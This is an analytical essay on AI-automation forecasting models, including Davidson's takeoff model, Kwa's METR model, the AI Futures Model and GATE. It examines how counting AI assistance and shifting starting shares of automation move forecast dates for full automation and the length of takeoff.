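All four usually bring the date forward, but they don't all shorten takeoff, which Davidson measures from 20% automation to 100%. Takeoff lasts longer if its start moves earlier by more than its end does, even though both come sooner.

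| What changes | Full automation | Measured takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance speeds up research | Earlier | Shorter, if the help continues during takeoff |
| Assistance brings investment forward | Earlier | Longer, if spending has less room to grow by the time takeoff starts |
| Current AI counts as more automated, with the same effective compute gap | Earlier | Shorter |
| Current AI counts as more automated, with the same requirement for full automation | Earlier | Longer |
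| Checked work counts toward the milestone | Earlier | Shorter or longer |

### Faster research before full automation

In the best-guess scenario in Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI automation doesn't speed anything up, and about 5 years if it does. Davidson also compares his dates with those of Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast based on the computing power of the brain. Help from AI that can't yet do everything brings full automation about six years closer, and faster growth in training budgets brings it about two years closer.

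These years all come from tasks that AI takes over. To see what assistance might add, we can start from a toy model in one of Davidson's footnotes, which reproduces the simulation's result surprisingly well. Let x be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, so that x falls from 1 to 0. Without help from AI, x falls at a speed of 1. With automation, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and x falls at a speed of 1/x. The time from a starting share x₀ to the end is then

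$$\int_0^{x_0} x\,dx = \frac{x_0^2}{2}$$

Takeoff starts at x₀ = 0.8, so reaching that point takes 0.32 units of time with automation and 0.8 without. The ratio is 2.5, close to the ratio of 12 years to 5.

Now suppose AI also helps with the remaining tasks, and cuts the human time they take to a fraction h of what it was. The speed becomes 1/(hx), and the crossing time becomes

$$\frac{h\,x_0^2}{2}$$

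If AI helps with half of the remaining tasks, with an assistance multiplier of 2, h is 0.75 and takeoff shortens from 0.32 units to 0.24. Since 0.8 units correspond to 12 years, one unit is 15 years, and that is a drop from 4.8 years to 3.6. A modeler who counted the assisted half as automated would start from x₀ = 0.4 and get a takeoff of only 1.2 years.

Assistance matters more relative to automation before takeoff, when AI can do few tasks alone. In the toy model, getting from x = 1 to x = 0.8 takes 3 years without AI. Automation saves about four months of that, and assistance with h = 0.75 saves another eight months. Assistance also saves 1.2 years during takeoff, so in total it brings full automation forward by almost two years.

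The toy model probably overstates the time saved, because it ignores diminishing returns and limits on computing power. Cutting human time by a quarter lets researchers do a third more work, but they may still have to wait for the same experiments. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labor, a third more work speeds up algorithmic progress by only 17%. Takeoff would then last about 4.1 years, and assistance would shorten it by eight months instead of fourteen.

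The calculation also assumes that the starting speed includes no AI assistance. If AI had already cut researchers' time to 0.9 of what it would be without AI when the starting speed was measured, only the improvement from 0.9 to 0.75 is new. The right multiplier is then 0.75/0.9, or 0.83, and takeoff lasts 4 years.

The AI Futures Project corrected a mistake of this kind in August 2026. Its model had treated the current rate of progress as if people had produced it without AI. According to the project, this underestimated how fast effective compute was growing and so overstated the value of each increase. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles three times a year while effective compute grows 12-fold, but the model assumes 8-fold growth. The model then calculates 3.3 doublings for each tenfold increase in effective compute, when the true figure is 2.8. Applied to the actual 12-fold growth, this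 gives a forecast of 3.6 doublings a year instead of the observed 3. Correcting the mistake therefore makes the forecast date later.

### What delayed the AI Futures Model

The largest published forecast change involving speed-ups before full automation came with the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025. The group's previous model was the basis for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. With median settings, that model forecast a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how the time horizon grows. The new model forecast the same milestone for December 2031, three to five years later.

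The group broke down the five-year version of the delay:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | 1 year |

Even the two years in the first row come only partly from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research. About half of the reduction in that estimate came from fixing a bug, and the other half from replacing an optimistic rule for filling in the speed-ups between the present and the milestone. The rest of the two years comes from accounting for diminishing returns to software research, which the old model left out. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever.

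That rule had a large effect on the middle of the forecast. Suppose AI speeds up research 1.1-fold today and will speed it up 16-fold at the milestone. The old model interpolated the logarithm of uplift, which gives an uplift of 4.2 when effective compute is halfway to the milestone on a logarithmic scale. If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially instead, as it approximately does in the newer model while the milestone is still far off, the halfway uplift is 2.2. The old model therefore includes much more AI-assisted research between today and the milestone.

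### Why the starting share matters less in Kwa's model

Kwa's model seems to support the opposite conclusion, because its forecast depends only modestly on the starting share. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032 (Kwa's note for METR gives both "mid-2032" and "late 2032"). That date depends mainly on how quickly capability turns into automation and how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns.

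In a rough calculation, the starting share affects the forecast date much less than the speed at which capability turns into automation. The calculation assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, Kwa's initial rate, with no further speed-up from AI. Starting at 50% instead of 25% brings 99% automation forward by about 15 months, while going from Kwa's slowest conversion of capability into automation to his fastest brings it forward by more than five years. The starting share has a smaller effect because uplift minus 1 is only three times as high at 50% as at 25%, and AI progress makes up that difference fairly quickly at either conversion speed.

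Kwa also sets current software growth at fivefold a year, whatever share of the research AI does at the start. If AI already does half of the research, more of this growth is due to AI, and less acceleration is still to come. This avoids the double counting that the AI Futures Project had to fix, and makes the starting share matter less.

The two results are compatible because the delay in the AI Futures Model came partly from changing the whole path of speed-ups between now and the milestone. That is closer to changing Kwa's conversion speed than his starting share. A counting rule matters most when it changes that path, for example by making automation appear to spread faster than it does.

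The starting value for uplift matters when forecasters are very unsure about it. In the simple uplift forecast that Lifland and colleagues described in August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, with uplift minus 1 doubling every 5 months. Those estimates put the milestone at about May 2028. Changing present uplift to his lower bound of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and changing it to the 4 from Anthropic's staff survey moves it to September 2027.

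Kwa's other sensitivity results suggest that his forecast is fairly robust. Strong diminishing returns (β of 0.9) move the date only to 2034. Slow automation alone moves it to 2036 only if AI needs more than 37 times as much effective compute to go from automating 50% of research tasks to automating 73%. By contrast, Kwa points out that the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. He hasn't tested his own model against earlier years, and says this is probably impossible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

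### What a higher starting share does to Davidson's model

In a later rerun of Davidson's model, the starting share has a much larger effect. The rerun made two changes. It used newer data from Epoch AI, in which effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and it assumed that AI from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

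| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original best guess, as given in the rerun | 2040 |
| Newer data on compute and algorithms only | Late 2034 |
| 2.5% starting share only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

So this one estimate moved the date by six to eight years, at least as much as the new data did. It is also largely a judgment about what counts as automation. The evidence for it included benchmarks on which AI matched researchers given about four hours, and interviews with researchers about what AI might automate. But the rerun describes 1% automation as a small amount of useful work on researchers' core tasks, which could include work by an assistant that needs constant supervision.

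The requirement for full automation depends more on whether the 2024 systems count as having automated any work than on the exact percentage. Davidson's original threshold for 1% automation was a thousand times the effective compute of those systems. If they are already at 1%, the requirement falls about 2,000-fold, from 10^36 effective FLOP to about 5 × 10^32. Raising the share to 2.5% lowers it only another 2.5-fold, to about 2 × 10^32. Someone who counts the 2024 systems as assistants, with an automated share well below 1%, has no reason to make the 2,000-fold reduction.

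The rerun kept the gap between 1% and 100% automation at six orders of magnitude, so a higher starting share necessarily lowered the requirement for full automation. A lower requirement also tends to shorten takeoff. When Davidson lowered the median requirement in his simulations from about 10^36 to about 10^31, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, and median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

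A modeler could instead keep the requirement at 10^36 and conclude that the gap is wider, which also makes full automation arrive earlier but slows takeoff. According to Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, full automation will probably happen before 2060 unless the requirement is very high and the gap is narrow, so that AI helps little until the end. Useful assistants are evidence against that combination, even if they automate no tasks.

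### Earlier investment

If AI assistants impress investors, the surge in spending that follows "wake-up" in Davidson's model could come earlier. Full automation would then arrive sooner, but takeoff could take longer because some of the growth in spending would happen before takeoff begins.

Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips could grow by three or four orders of magnitude before reaching its cap, and that this room for growth would shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030. The share triples every year during the surge, so a surge that starts two years earlier uses up about one order of magnitude of that room in the two extra years.

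His rough calculation without AI automation assumes a gap of four orders of magnitude, of which the rising share of chips covers one. Better chips, better software and more total spending cover the other three, together adding about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about 8 years. If the share of chips has already reached its cap when takeoff begins, those three sources have to cover all four orders of magnitude, and takeoff lasts 10 years.

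Takeoff ends sooner because research budgets and total spending on chips start to grow earlier. Reaching the cap earlier doesn't change the end date if developers would have reached it before then anyway. The head start could matter a good deal for chips, because Davidson ties hardware progress to cumulative research spending. If annual spending suddenly starts to grow at 17% a year instead of 5%, growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to pass 10%.

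This has no counterpart in the default version of GATE, where heavy investment starts in the first year.

### When the milestone itself moves

Counting supervised AI work toward a milestone can change its forecast date even when the AI itself is no different. Suppose AI can do every task under supervision with a tenth of the effective compute it needs to do the task alone. If supervised work counts, takeoff starts and ends at a tenth of the effective compute, so the ratio between the two stays the same. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the rerun of Davidson's model, the forecast date for full automation moves about 11 months earlier. If supervision reduces the compute needed for hard tasks by a larger factor than for easy ones, the end of takeoff moves more than the start, and the measured takeoff gets shorter.

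Davidson and Kwa both assume that people spend no time on automated tasks, so a lenient definition of automation would also make their models overstate how much research speeds up.

Davidson's best-guess date comes about five years sooner if giving an AI extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run. Some of those five years shouldn't count if people rather than software have to pick the best of the AI's answers.

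The AI Futures Project's milestones are stricter. The layoff test for the Automated Coder compares AI working without human help to people working without AI. The test for a *Superhuman AI Researcher* makes the same comparison with the world's best human researchers.

The "dramatically accelerated progress" milestone in Anthropic's safety policy counts AI assistance in full. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when AI capabilities improve at twice their best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already reached this milestone. A company can reach it while researchers still check most of what AI produces, so it doesn't mark the date of full automation.

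### Original and updated dates

The forecasts refer to different milestones, so only dates within a row are comparable.

| Forecast | Milestone | Original date | Updated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 (median of simulations) | Late 2028 (central settings of the rerun) |
| GATE | AI can do all economically useful tasks | 2034 | None |
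| Kwa | AI automates 99% of AI research | 2032 | None |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

The two dates for Davidson's model are slightly different statistics. His median of 2043 comes from thousands of simulations. His single best-guess scenario gave 2044 in his own summary and 2040 in the rerun's account of the interactive model. The rerun's scenarios range from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. The AI Futures Project, which supplied the 2034 date for GATE, also found that Davidson's model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

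Takeoff lengths vary too. Davidson's simulations have a median of 2.9 years for the whole economy, with a tenth under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, his best guess is 3 years for the economy and 5 for AI research. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that takeoff from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. Kwa doesn't use his model to forecast takeoff after AI has automated research.

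### New evidence or new counting

The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update mostly responded to new data. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and the newest models continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The strong performance of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also prompted him to lower the requirement for the Automated Coder milestone. He had expected that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, and now thought one-year tasks would be enough.

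In August the group made uplift, which includes assistance, its preferred way of setting the date. This was a larger change in counting, but the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier. Three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for all three, as the group acknowledges in a note about possible bias.

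The November update was a response to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give a range of dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

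| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the labor uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

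The earliest date depends most on how the model represents assistance. The simulations usually produce a 1.7-fold speed-up only if AI in September 2026 already chooses experiments as well as a median researcher. A real laboratory could get some of that speed-up from weaker AI whose work people direct and check. If so, the simulations overestimate what AI can do alone, and the forecast of February 2027 is too early. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date became later.

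Another of their methods extrapolates how much additional uplift comes with each point on a capabilities index. With this method, giving *less* credit to past assistance can bring the date forward. If staff reports of past uplift are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, the whole speed-up must have happened within twelve months, and the date is July 2027. Underestimating past assistance can therefore make growth look too fast.

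Commentators also disagree about whether AI caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, which may be because Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later. METR's account is partly compatible with this explanation. Lorica reports that METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

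If nostalgebraist is right, matching simulations to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is a mistake, and there is less reason to expect further acceleration. The date from extrapolating AI's research skill would change much less, because that method assumes only that the recent pace continues. It still gives 2027. But Cotra's more dramatic extrapolation, in which superintelligence arrives within a year, requires the acceleration to compound.

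### GATE's growth rates and the missing rerun

GATE's forecasts of economic growth rise quickly as AI automates more tasks. When AI can do 30% of tasks, world output may grow by more than 20% a year, and growth passes 30% when AI can do about 50% to 70%. With the default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. *GATE* projects growth at 2 to 20 times the historical rate of about 3% during automation, and recommends treating the results as qualitative.

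These growth rates apply only to tasks that AI can do alone. GATE's growth comes from adding digital workers in large numbers, which isn't possible if each copy needs a person's attention. So if AI helps with 30% of tasks in the economy, growth won't necessarily be near 20%.

Assistance would still raise growth, but it would hardly change the date of full automation. In the earlier example, where people do half of all tasks three times as fast, output in GATE's production function rises by 38%. Spread over five years, that adds six to seven percentage points a year to growth. If the planner spends the same share of output on AI, the largest training run also grows by 38%. At the average pace implied by full automation in 2034, this would bring the date forward by about two months. Assistance would move the date more if it entered GATE's equation for software research.

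No one appears to have published a rerun of Davidson's model or GATE in which assisted tasks are a separate category. For Davidson's model, a first attempt wouldn't need many changes. In the simplest version of his equation for software research, one could divide the number of human researchers by h:

$$I = \left(\frac{L}{h}\right)^{1-f} C^{f}$$

With h = 0.75, assistance raises research input by 26% when AI has automated 20% of tasks, but by only 6% when it has automated 80%. The modeler would also have to lower the starting speed to remove the assistance it already includes, and decide how h changes as effective compute grows.
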